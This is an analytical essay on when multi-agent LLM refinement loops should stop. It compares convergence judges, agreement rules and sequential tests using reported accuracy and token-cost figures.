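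Most other measurements also show a bias toward acceptance. In one comparison cited by *Checking the Checkers*, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer. In another test covered by *Checking the Checkers*, however, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of them as defective and o3-mini flagged none, but with so few queries the differences weren't statistically significant.

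### Which question leads to which error

The results look less contradictory when sorted by the question the model was asked. For each result, the last column shows the error that a convergence judge would make if it had the same tendency.

| Question to the model | Result | Likely error in a refinement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Do these answers need another round? (Chen and colleagues) | Some loops ended while accuracy could still rise | False stop, in spite of any cautious wording |
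| Is the new version better than the old one? (Cayir and colleagues) | Near-random choices once the versions are similar | Either error, with no steady direction |
| Is this correct or valid? (Jain and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, Tanveer) | Usually lenient, but some models reject a third of correct work | False stop for most models |
| Do you accept this report, and if not, what should change? (Bokov and colleagues) | First-round acceptance from 0% to 82% | Depends on the model |
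| Does this meet the requirement, and if not, what is the fault and the repair? (Jin and Chen) | More correct work rejected by every model | False continue |
| Can you make this better? (Stroganov) | Most models other than Claude kept going | False continue |

The translation is loose, because a model can be strict about correctness and careless about agreement. But the pattern suggests that a bias toward continuing comes mainly from the prompt. Models tend to approve when asked a plain question about quality, and the same models become stricter when told to look for faults or improvements. The TUMIX prompt belongs with the fault-finding questions. The strength of the effect depends on the model, and a few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B as a medical reviewer, object to almost everything at first.

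False continues can also become common without any bias in the prompt or the model. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of automatic judges in educational software, reports that false alarms became the main kind of failure once real failures were rare. The same thing should happen in a refinement loop as the answers converge. Suppose a judge orders another round in 90% of cases where the answers differ and in 10% of cases where they agree. If the answers still differ in 80 of 100 loops, the judge orders 74 further rounds, of which 2 are unnecessary. If they still differ in only 10 of 100, it orders 18, of which 9 are unnecessary. The judge is equally accurate in both situations, but half of its continues are false in the second.

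## Why do differences in wording keep the loop running?

After a few rounds, the candidates differ mostly in the text around their answers. Chen and colleagues found that the TUMIX agents gradually converge on a single answer, right or wrong. But a judge that counts phrasing as a difference can stop the loop only when the explanations also match, which is unlikely to happen even with more rounds.

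### Rewriting rarely settles on one text

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, always starting from its previous version. They told the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping the same claims and numbers, to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, and to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal.

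They measured each revision by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next. They divided this by the length of the longer version, so 0 means that nothing changed. With the model's default settings, the average distance closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second and so on. On this curve, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the fourth 1.1%. The first term then fades away and leaves the residual level of 0.7%. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, that is about ten characters per revision, enough to replace a word or two.

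The residual level is an average, and many individual revisions changed nothing. At the default settings, 47 of the 50 abstracts went through at least one revision without changing. But the tenth revision left only 28 unchanged, so 19 abstracts that had stopped changing at some earlier point changed again in the tenth. Much of this change comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature 0, every abstract reached an unchanged revision, and the tenth revision left 46 of the 50 unchanged. But designers of refinement loops have a reason not to use temperature 0, because Chen and colleagues found that sampling at a high temperature makes it more likely that at least one candidate is right.

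Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original versions of ten abstracts with their first and tenth revisions, to check whether the revisions improved them. It chose the tenth as best every time and gave all versions full marks for technical accuracy. The average clarity score rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the originals to 4.7 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth. All ten abstracts came from the temperature-0 runs, where the text usually stopped changing after two or three revisions. The check therefore supports a few rounds of editing, but it can't show whether the changes that continue at the default settings improve anything. Wu and colleagues describe those changes as mostly punctuation, hyphenation and minor phrasing.

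The text changes more when the prompt asks for new wording. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row, and the text tended to alternate between two wordings. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate says that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again. The same alternation appeared when models polished a paragraph, and switching between models or between prompts did not stop it. These models are older than GPT-5.5, and paraphrasing requires some change in wording.

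Both experiments measure stability, but a convergence judge checks for agreement. Fifteen explanations could all stop changing and still differ from one another. Since the TUMIX agents write each response from scratch, their wording probably varies by much more than 0.7%, although nobody appears to have measured it. A judge that treats differences in phrasing as disagreement can therefore decide to continue after every round.

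### Fifteen answers make 105 pairs

More answers make the problem worse. If every answer must match every other, n answers require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three answers and 105 for fifteen. If each pair passes independently with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is p raised to the number of pairs.

| Chance that one pair passes | All pairs pass, 3 answers | All pairs pass, 15 answers |
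|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.5% |

If a judge wrongly reports a disagreement in 1 of every 100 pairs of answers, the loop still has a 97% chance of stopping when three answers agree in substance. With fifteen such answers, the same judge triggers another round about two times out of three. To keep the chance of stopping at 97% with fifteen answers, the judge could wrongly report a disagreement in only about 3 of every 10,000 pairs.

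The 35% figure assumes that pairs of answers match or mismatch independently, and this simplification matters a good deal. Mismatches might instead arise only from an occasional odd answer that fails to match any of the others. If 0.5% of answers are odd in this way, each pair still matches 99% of the time, but all fifteen answers match about 93% of the time, because the mismatches are concentrated in a few rounds.

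Members of real groups also adjust to one another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) had groups of small Qwen3 models try to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number to another. Groups of 4 agreed on one of their starting numbers in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 did so in 33.3%. Most of the failed runs reached the limit of 50 rounds without agreeing. A group of 16 has 120 pairs and a group of 4 has 6, so if pairs agreed independently, the larger groups would have succeeded at a rate of 0.466²⁰, or less than one in a million.

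Group size therefore affected the numbers much less than the pair calculation suggests. Explanations may fit that calculation better, because the agents in that game were trying to match one another's numbers, while the TUMIX agents are trying to find the right answer and their prompt gives them no reason to copy one another's wording.

A judge also reads all the answers in one call instead of making 105 separate comparisons, and may overlook some differences. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, either one criterion at a time or all at once. Checking all the criteria at once made the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark a criterion as met, but had much less effect on GPT-OSS-20B. If the same holds for comparing answers, a weak judge would overlook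 many differences in wording, along with some differences in substance.

### Does listing the differences first affect the verdict?

The TUMIX judge lists differences before it decides whether to stop, which could make it continue more often when it should stop. This is a hypothesis, because no experiment appears to have varied the order of these two steps for a convergence judge.

The closest test of order is another part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which the models wrote a critique either before or after deciding whether an answer met a criterion. The models were stricter when they wrote the critique first. They caught more of the unmet criteria but also rejected more of the criteria that the answer did meet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique may sway a weaker model's verdict. Order can't be the only influence, though, since the models that Jin and Chen tested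 became stricter even when they gave the verdict first.

Reasoning before the verdict also seems to make ties rarer. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide which of two answers was better for each of 500 prompts. The result was a tie in 18.5% of cases when the model reasoned first and in 43.5% when it gave only a verdict. When the instructions put accuracy first, the figures were 21.1% and 52.7%.

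Part of this gap may have other causes. The standard instructions for a verdict without reasoning also left out several steps, such as correcting mistakes in the answers. Yorke showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the two verdicts cancelled out, so a judge that always favoured the first answer would be recorded as calling only ties. Choosing the better answer is also a different task from deciding whether two answers have the same meaning. Still, in three of the pairs, both answers passed Yorke's checks for correctness and differed only in presentation, yet the judge named a winner each time, and the winner changed with the judge's instructions or model.

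If the order matters, the contents of the list may matter too. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes a two-phase prompt in which the model first lists what a program must do and then checks the program against each item. It reports that the model rejected correct code less often with this prompt. A convergence judge could similarly first list what each answer tells the reader to believe or do, and then look for differences.

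### Differences that matter

Suppose someone asks, "The tyre-pressure light in my car has come on. Can I drive to work?" and three agents reply:

1. "Check the tyres before you drive. It may be a puncture, though cold weather is a common cause."
2. "It may be a puncture or just the cold, so check the tyres before driving."
3. "Cold weather often sets off the light, but so does a puncture. Check the tyres before you drive."

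The first answer opens with the advice, the second gives the two causes equal weight, and the third begins with the harmless cause. The TUMIX prompt would require another round, but this would be a false continue, because a reader of any of the three answers would check the tyres and then decide.

Now a fourth agent replies: "Cold weather often sets off the light, so it is usually nothing to worry about. It may be a puncture, though, and checking the tyres would tell you." This answer mentions the same two causes and the same check as the others, and contradicts none of them. But its emphasis makes a necessary check seem optional, and many readers would conclude that they could drive off without doing it. Stopping here would therefore be a false stop.

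An instruction to ignore emphasis would therefore replace one error with the other. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025), which describes a way to combine several responses into one, includes a comparison prompt that tells the model to disregard tone, level of detail and "implied significance or emphasis" as long as the core facts are the same. The fourth answer would probably then count as equivalent to the first three. Two texts also count as equivalent under this prompt if one contains only part of the other's information, so "It may be a puncture or just the cold" would match the second answer even though it omits the advice to check the tyres.

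It is better to judge a difference by its effect on the answer. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well models write Chinese court judgments, does this for legal issues. It treats two statements of an issue as equivalent if their differences in wording, order or "non-material detail" leave the question before the court unchanged. If one statement is broader than the other, they are only partially equivalent.

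For answers to ordinary questions, a difference is material if it changes the conclusion, the conditions under which the conclusion holds, or the confidence behind it. Small changes to the first answer about the tyres illustrate this.

| What changes | New version | Likely effect on the reader | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Look over the tyres before setting off." | None | No |
| Conclusion | "There is no need to check the tyres." | Drives off | Yes |
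| Conditions | "Check the tyres first if the car pulls to one side." | Skips the check if the car runs straight | Yes |
| Confidence | "It is almost certainly the cold, but check the tyres." | May not bother to check | Yes |

The fourth agent's answer fails on the conclusion, because it drops the advice to check before driving, and on confidence, because it plays down the risk. The judge only has to determine whether the emphasis has changed one of these three things, so it doesn't need a separate rule about emphasis.

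A difference in reasoning matters only if the user wants the reasons. In the prime-number example, one agent might give 13 because it is the next prime, and another because 11 plus 2 is 13. These answers agree unless the user has asked for an explanation.

Models do seem to weigh some differences by their effect on meaning. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models scored the similarity of two documents that differed by one small change. For every model, inserting "not" lowered the scores most and swapping a conjunction lowered them least. But the models may have been reacting only to the word "not", since every negation in the experiment used it. Swapping a conjunction can also matter. "Check the tyres if the car pulls to one side or the steering feels heavy" applies to more drivers than the same sentence with "and".

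## What does another round cost, and what does it gain?

A judge that triggers extra rounds because answers are worded differently does little harm if each round takes little compute, and it may even help if the answers keep improving. On Chen and colleagues' hardest test, the TUMIX agents' answers kept improving, but the gains shrank quickly after the first revision.

### The price of a round

Much of the computation in a round goes to agents reading one another's responses. If every agent reads all the responses from the previous round, three agents do 9 readings and fifteen do 225. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) shows that this reading grows with the square of the number of agents. It proposes that one lead agent consult at most one other per round, so that the amount of reading no longer depends on the number of agents.

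Suppose each response is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the judge writes 500 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, one round of revision on one question costs:

| | 3 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read the previous responses | $0.072 | $1.80 |
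| Agents write new responses | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Judge reads the new responses and gives its verdict | $0.044 | $0.14 |
| Total | $0.236 | $2.54 |

This leaves out the question and any tool use, so a real TUMIX round would use more tokens. TUMIX passes on only the latest responses, but some systems pass on the responses from every earlier round, so each round uses more tokens than the last. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that a debate of this kind on grade-school mathematics, with three agents and five rounds, used 59,500 tokens.

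The judge accounts for about 6% of the cost with fifteen agents and 19% with three. A judge with an elaborate task can use far more tokens than the agents. In the draft-and-criticise loops of *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a judge scored every draft on four measures. Loops that consulted this judge every round stopped after an average of 2.4 rounds, yet they used 129% more tokens than loops that ran all six rounds without it, and their answers were no better. If every round of writing and criticism used about the same number of tokens, the judge used more than 80% of the total. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens at the same measured quality.

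### The marginal-gain rule

Chen and colleagues state when a loop ought to stop. If Aᵣ is the accuracy after round r, the expected gain from one more round is

Δᵣ = E[Aᵣ₊₁ − Aᵣ | signals up to round r],

where E stands for the expected value, given everything the program has observed so far. The loop should stop at the first round where

Δᵣ ≤ λ × (cost of one more round).

The factor λ converts cost into units of accuracy. Someone willing to pay a lot for a slightly better chance of a right answer would choose a small λ, which would make the loop run longer.

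The loop can't measure its accuracy while it runs, so it has to estimate Δᵣ. Chen and colleagues suggest three signals: growing agreement among the answers, the margin between the two most common answers, and how widely the answers are spread. If all fifteen agents answer 13, another round will probably change nothing, whereas an 8–7 split between 13 and 17 could easily flip. TUMIX uses the judge's decision instead of calculating these signals, but the judge's prompt doesn't mention cost or the likely gain in accuracy. A judge that follows the prompt will order another round over a shift in emphasis, even if the round costs far more than any gain could be worth.

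The rule is easier to apply afterwards, when the accuracy of each round is known. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the average accuracy of the fifteen agents changed from round to round as follows.

| Round | Average accuracy | Gain from one more round | If a round must earn 1 point | If a round must earn 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.13% | 7.59 points | Continue | Continue |
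| 2 | 28.72% | 1.65 points | Continue | **Stop** |
| 3 | 30.37% | 1.33 points | Continue | |
| 4 | 31.70% | 0.46 points | **Stop** | |
| 5 | 32.16% | 0.21 points | | |
| 6 | 32.37% | | | |

A round on the whole test takes at least 37,500 agent calls, one per agent per question. Round 2 gave the average agent about 190 more correct answers, or one for every 200 calls. Round 5 gave it about 12 more, or one for every 3,300 calls.

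The rule looks only one round ahead, so it works if gains shrink steadily but can stop too early if they don't. The agent that could search the web but not run code scored 29.04% in round 2, 28.84% in round 3 and 32.08% in round 4. Applied to that agent alone, the rule would have stopped after round 2 and missed a gain of three percentage points.

### The vote gains less than the average agent

TUMIX returns the answer that wins a vote among its agents, so another round improves the returned answer only if it changes the winner. The average accuracy of the agents can rise without this happening. Suppose nine of 15 agents have the right answer in round 2 and the other six adopt it in round 3. Average accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the returned answer was already right in round 2.

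TUMIX returned the right answer to 32.3% of the questions, although most of its loops seem to have ended after round 2, when the average agent was right only 28.7% of the time. After five rounds, a vote and a randomly chosen agent both scored 32.4%, so much of the later rise in the table probably comes from agents joining a majority that was already right. The rule would probably lead to stopping earlier if it were applied to the accuracy of the returned answer instead of the average agent accuracy in the table.

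The scores also come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models have far exceeded them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the same test, even though it refused 9% of the questions. A model that gets more questions right at the first attempt has fewer mistakes to correct, so its gains per round could be quite different.

### Do later rounds help elsewhere?

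In other experiments, too, the gains mostly came early. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) followed debates for as many as 14 rounds and found that they reached most of their useful performance in the first few. Accuracy in round 3 was not clearly different from accuracy in rounds 2, 4 or 5, while the computation used kept rising. Adding a rule for when to stop helped on some tasks but took more computation than a short debate of fixed length. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as debates got longer, and on a set of mathematics problems it declined slightly after the first rounds. Adding agents was generally more worthwhile than adding rounds in those tests, although the amount of text to read grows much faster with the number of agents.

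*SKIMIX* (Luo, 2026) used the marginal-gain rule and the judge from TUMIX with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents differed in the skills they could use. The table gives their average accuracy on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and on GPQA, the science test.

| Test | Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
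| AIME | 3 | 10.0% | 62.2% | 70.0% |
| AIME | 15 | 28.7% | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| GPQA | 1 | 66.0% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| GPQA | 3 | 56.0% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| GPQA | 15 | 64.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |

Luo concludes that round 2 brings most of the gain and round 3 adds little or does harm. That fits the results for groups of fifteen, but a single agent revising its own work gained at least as much in round 3 as in round 2 on both tests. A group has many attempts to learn from when round 2 begins, which may be why it runs out of improvements sooner.

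These figures are rough because they come from only 30 AIME problems and 50 GPQA questions. Luo also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. Some first attempts may have been cut off before reaching an answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of another round.

### What did the TUMIX judge save?

Chen and colleagues' figure of 49% of the model calls includes the judge's calls. Loops with the judge used about 46% of the tokens, for nearly the same accuracy. The saving is larger in tokens than in calls because the judge often stops the loop before the later rounds, which use more tokens than the first two.

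The baseline for the 49% is less clear. The paper's introduction compares the judge with both a fixed number of rounds and a rule that stops when the majority answer stays the same for two consecutive rounds, while the experiment section compares it with "unlimited refinement". One percentage can't describe both settings in the introduction unless they used the same number of calls, and a rule that can stop early should normally use fewer.

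The estimated average loop length depends on the baseline. The earlier estimate of 2.45 rounds assumes a baseline of five rounds. If the baseline is the six rounds in the accuracy table, the average is 2.9. The stable-majority rule is the least likely baseline. The judge never ends a loop before round 2, so the rule would have had to average at least 4.1 rounds for the judge to use only 49% as many calls.

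The accuracy of the three stopping rules was almost the same.

| Model and test | Judge | Stable majority | Fixed five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 32.3% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 87.9% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, average** | **72.3%** | **72.3%** | **71.9%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 21.2% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
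| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 77.3% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, average** | **60.6%** | **60.7%** | **60.4%** |

The stable-majority rule's average score tied with the judge's on one model and was 0.1 points higher on the other. This doesn't support Chen and colleagues' statement that the alternatives to the judge gave "only worse performance". Differences this small mean little, since 0.2 points on GPQA's 198 questions is less than half a question.

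The judge could still be the better choice if it reaches this accuracy at a lower cost. But the paper doesn't give a separate cost for the stable-majority rule, and the table shows each rule's best result across the minimum numbers of rounds that Chen and colleagues tested. The stable-majority rule may have needed a higher minimum than the judge to do equally well. If it didn't, a few lines of code could replace the judge and avoid its extra model calls.

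The judge has a clearer advantage over running a fixed five rounds. If five rounds is the baseline, the judge matched its accuracy with about half the calls. On GPQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge scored 1.2 points higher, or about two questions. The agents' average accuracy on GPQA fell after round 2, so the expected gain from another round was negative. Under the marginal-gain rule, refinement should then stop even if another round would take no extra compute.

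### The price of a false continue

Suppose the answers already agree in substance, but at each check the judge wrongly triggers another round with probability m. Let K be the number of rounds left before the hard cap. If the judge first runs after round 2 and the cap is five rounds, K is 3.

The loop runs one unnecessary round with probability m. It runs another only if the judge makes the same mistake again, so if the errors are independent, that happens with probability m². The expected number of unnecessary rounds is therefore

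m + m² + … + mᴷ = m(1 − mᴷ)/(1 − m).

The errors may not be independent. The judge might fail to stop the same loops at every check, for example because their explanations always differ in wording. A share m of the loops then runs to the cap, and the expected number of unnecessary rounds is mK.

| m | K | Independent errors | Same loops refused every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.95 | 2.4 |
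| 0.8 | 10 | 3.57 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

Repeated objections matter most when the cap is high or the judge is otherwise accurate. If errors are independent and m = 0.8, the expected number of extra rounds never exceeds 4, however high the cap, but if the judge repeats its objections, that number grows in proportion to the cap.

The evidence on which pattern is more common is indirect. Zhang and colleagues had judges evaluate the same answer against the same criterion five times. In the medical part, repeated verdicts matched around 90% of the time. The judge in Cayir and colleagues' experiment repeated its final choice only about half the time. A refinement loop gives the judge new text every round, which should make its errors less regular. But a judge that objects to differences in wording will find some in almost any set of new explanations, so mK is probably the better estimate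 for a judge that follows the TUMIX prompt literally.

The actual TUMIX judge can't have made this error very often. With five rounds as the baseline, the average loop ran only about 0.45 rounds beyond the minimum of two, and some of those extra rounds must have been justified. If m had been 0.8, false continues would have accounted for all 0.45 extra rounds even if only 23% of the loops had reached agreement by round 2, or only 19% with repeated objections.

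### The price of a false stop

Now suppose the answers still differ in substance, and at each check the judge wrongly stops the loop with probability 0.1. If the difference lasts through three checks and the errors are independent, the loop stops too soon with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An error rate that looks acceptable for a single verdict can therefore produce a much higher one for the whole loop. If the judge misjudges the same loops every time, the probability stays at 10%, because a loop that continues after the first check also continues after the others. Repeated errors make false continues waste more rounds but make false stops less frequent.

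*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested a judge that could end a model's multi-round document search early. Of the judge's 69 early stops, 27 were unsafe. Overall accuracy was only 0.625 percentage points lower than without the judge, because the average included questions on which the judge had not intervened. The net saving is uncertain, since the experiment counted the searches avoided but not the computation needed to run the judge.

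### Trading one error for the other

Raising the score a judge requires before stopping prevents some early stops, but it also prolongs exchanges that have already succeeded. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model could put two batches of five questions to a larger one, and a judge ended the exchange if it rated the small model's answer at least 7 out of 10. The judge often ended it after the first batch, before the small model had received enough guidance.

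A hypothetical set of 100 loops illustrates the trade-off between cost and gain. Each loop has just finished round 2 and has a hard cap of five rounds. In 60 loops the answers agree in substance, and in the other 40 they differ and would keep differing until the cap. All errors are assumed to be independent.

| Judge | False-continue probability per check | False-stop probability per check | Unnecessary rounds | Loops stopped too soon |
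|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 26 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 37 | 11 |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.02 | 117 | 2 |

Replacing the lenient judge with the moderate one adds about 2 unnecessary rounds for every false stop it prevents. Going from moderate to strict adds more than 9. With fifteen agents, a round costs $2.54, so preventing a false stop costs about $5 in the first case and $24 in the second, not counting the further rounds that the split loops then run.

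Preventing a false stop is worth the money only if more discussion would correct the answer. If it does in one case out of ten, each additional right answer costs about $50 in unnecessary rounds with the moderate judge and about $240 with the strict judge. On a task like GPQA, where further rounds lowered accuracy, a false stop may even improve the result.

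## Which stopping rules restrain or replace the judge's verdict?

A single NO from a judge can trigger a $2.54 round over a difference in wording, so a designer may want to limit the power of any one verdict. One way is to add up the judge's scores over several rounds before acting on them. Other rules use no overall verdict and stop when enough candidates match, when the text stops changing, or when a revision is no better than the version it was meant to improve.

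### Adding up the judge's scores

The score that Morandi's judge gives after each round is noisy, since the same degree of agreement might earn 0.6 in one round and 0.8 in the next. Morandi handles the noise with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and researchers also use to monitor clinical trials. The test compares two hypotheses, here that the agents have converged and that they haven't, and stops taking measurements once the evidence clearly favors one.

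1. The designer first collects the judge's scores from debates that converged and from debates that didn't, and fits a distribution to each set. In Morandi's worked example, the scores follow Beta(6, 3) after convergence, with an average of 0.67, and Beta(3.5, 6) otherwise, with an average of 0.37. (A beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1, and its two parameters set where the values cluster and how widely they spread.)
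2. After each round, the program calculates how much more likely the new score is under the first distribution than under the second, and takes the logarithm. With these two distributions, a score s contributes 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.58.
3. The program adds this number to the total from earlier rounds.
4. If the total reaches +2.94, the loop stops with a finding of consensus. If it reaches −2.94, the loop stops with a finding of no consensus. In between, the agents revise again.
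5. If neither happens within eight rounds, the hard cap ends the loop and the program returns the best answer it has.

The boundary depends on the error rates that the designer will accept. If both error rates are 5%, the boundary is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the scores so far must be 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Suppose the answers agree in substance, and the judge gives them the same score every round.

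| Score each round | Added per round | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +4.71 | Consensus after 1 round |
| 0.60 | +0.89 | Consensus after 4 rounds |
| 0.50 | −0.23 | No decision, so the loop runs to the cap |
| 0.40 | −1.34 | "No consensus" after 3 rounds |

The second row shows the method's advantage with a strict judge that never scores above 0.60. A fixed threshold of 0.85 would keep the loop running to its cap, but here the judge's middling scores add up and end it. The last two rows show the method's limit. Adding up scores cancels random errors but compounds systematic ones, so a judge that marks down every set of answers for its wording can lead the program to the wrong conclusion.

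Calibration can fix this. If a strict judge typically gives 0.5 to answers that agree and 0.2 to answers that don't, 0.5 will count as a sign of convergence under distributions fitted to its scores. This works only while the judge, the prompt and the type of question stay the same. Morandi recommends calibrating on 50 to 100 debates per subject and recalibrating whenever the consensus rate changes by more than five percentage points.

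Morandi also simulated fitted distributions that were off by up to 25%, and the loop lasted at most about half a round longer or shorter. But if all four parameters change by the same factor, as the description suggests, the two averages stay at 0.67 and 0.37 and only the spread changes. In that case, the simulation doesn't cover a judge that has become stricter since the calibration.

The method also assumes that each round's score is independent of the previous one, which is unlikely when the agents build on one another's answers. In simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores raised the rate of false stops from 1.5% to 6.5%. A judge that objects to the wording in every round would produce a much higher correlation.

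The loop stops sooner when the scores separate the two hypotheses well. In the worked example, each round of a converged debate adds an average of 1.99 to the log-likelihood ratio, so Wald's approximation for the expected number of rounds is (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94)/1.99, or 1.33. The simulated average was higher, at 2.34, because a loop can't stop partway through a round and usually overshoots the boundary. When Morandi moved the distributions closer together, so that a round added only 0.70, the average over converged and unconverged debates rose to 4.68 rounds, and 14.2% of the loops hit the cap. As the average contribution approaches zero, almost every loop hits the cap.

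In the simulations, the test was right about convergence 98.3% of the time and took 2.38 rounds on average. A simpler rule, which stops at the first score of 0.85 or more, was right 79.5% of the time and took 6.79 rounds. The comparison puts the simpler rule at a disadvantage, because only about one in ten scores from a converged debate reaches 0.85 under these distributions. Morandi also chose the distributions to produce a planned number of rounds, so the simulated reduction in rounds is not evidence about real debates.

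### The sequential test on real questions

Morandi ran real debates among three agents (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 200 questions from each of two tests. Claude Opus 4.6 also served as the judge. The comparison included a debate fixed at five rounds and a plain majority vote on the agents' first answers.

| Test | Procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
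|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Single vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Single vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test used about a quarter as many calls as the five-round debate. The single vote used even fewer and was at least as accurate on both benchmarks. A loop that stops after round 1 does the same as the single vote, plus a call to the judge. Since 98% of the GSM8K loops stopped there, the gap between the sequential test's 97.0% and the single vote's 99.0%, about four questions, is probably chance. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The questions were too easy for these agents to show whether the rule can identify debates worth continuing.

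On MMLU, 99.5% of the loops ran to the cap of eight rounds because of how Morandi calibrated the test. The original design compared debates that converged with debates that didn't. Morandi instead fitted one distribution to debates that ended on the right answer and the other to debates that ended on a wrong one. The judge gave high scores to right and wrong answers alike, so its strictness doesn't explain the long runs, and the score could not separate the two groups.

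Under the fitted distributions, a perfect score of 1.00 on MMLU adds only about 0.07, so even eight perfect scores total roughly 0.6, far short of 2.94. Under the distributions from the worked example, a single score of 0.95 would have added about 8.3 and ended the loop at once. Most of these extra rounds were therefore false continues, which happened because agreement didn't predict correctness.

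On GSM8K, by contrast, a single score could count for too much. In one debate, all three agents answered correctly, and the judge's score of 1.00 added 266.7 to the running total, about 90 times the boundary. A calibration set of 40 questions, probably with only one wrong answer, can't justify such certainty.

Morandi sees the MMLU result as a useful warning, because calibration shows before deployment that the judge's score is uninformative, and suggests rejecting the judge for such a task. That is sensible, but someone has to act on the warning. Otherwise, the rule keeps running until it reaches the cap, even though a single vote would be enough.

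The judges in TUMIX and in the 2023 debate system of Liang and colleagues could both end a loop early, so Morandi is wrong to write that earlier debate systems, including Liang's, all used a fixed number of rounds. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ended a debate as soon as all the agents agreed. Morandi does add a way to accumulate calibrated scores toward a chosen error rate.

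### Enough agents for enough rounds

Ruan and colleagues stop a loop once enough candidates have matched for enough consecutive rounds, by default two of three agents for two rounds. They compared this rule with a debate that has a fixed round limit and waits for every agent in every round. TUMIX's stable-majority rule is similar to theirs.

| Test | Accuracy, fixed limit | Accuracy, agreement rule | Output tokens, fixed limit | Output tokens, agreement rule |
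|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 97% | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| AIME | 60% | 60% | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| Olympiad problems | 49.5% | 47% | 73,800 | 64,800 |

The savings are large on easy questions and modest on hard ones, where agents take longer to agree. Some of them come from a second feature, which cancels any agents still writing once enough answers match. This matters a great deal for speed, because on AIME the slowest of three commercial models averaged 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest averaged 5.8.

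Ruan and colleagues also varied each setting separately. On GSM8K, accepting a majority that had lasted only one round gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two rounds raised this to about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds gave no further improvement, and four rounds took twice as long per problem as one. With five agents on olympiad problems, accepting the first answer to arrive gave almost no correct answers, while requiring three matching answers gave about 43% accuracy. Requiring four or all five to match also gave about 43% but increased waiting time by up to 26%. Each of these results comes from a single test.

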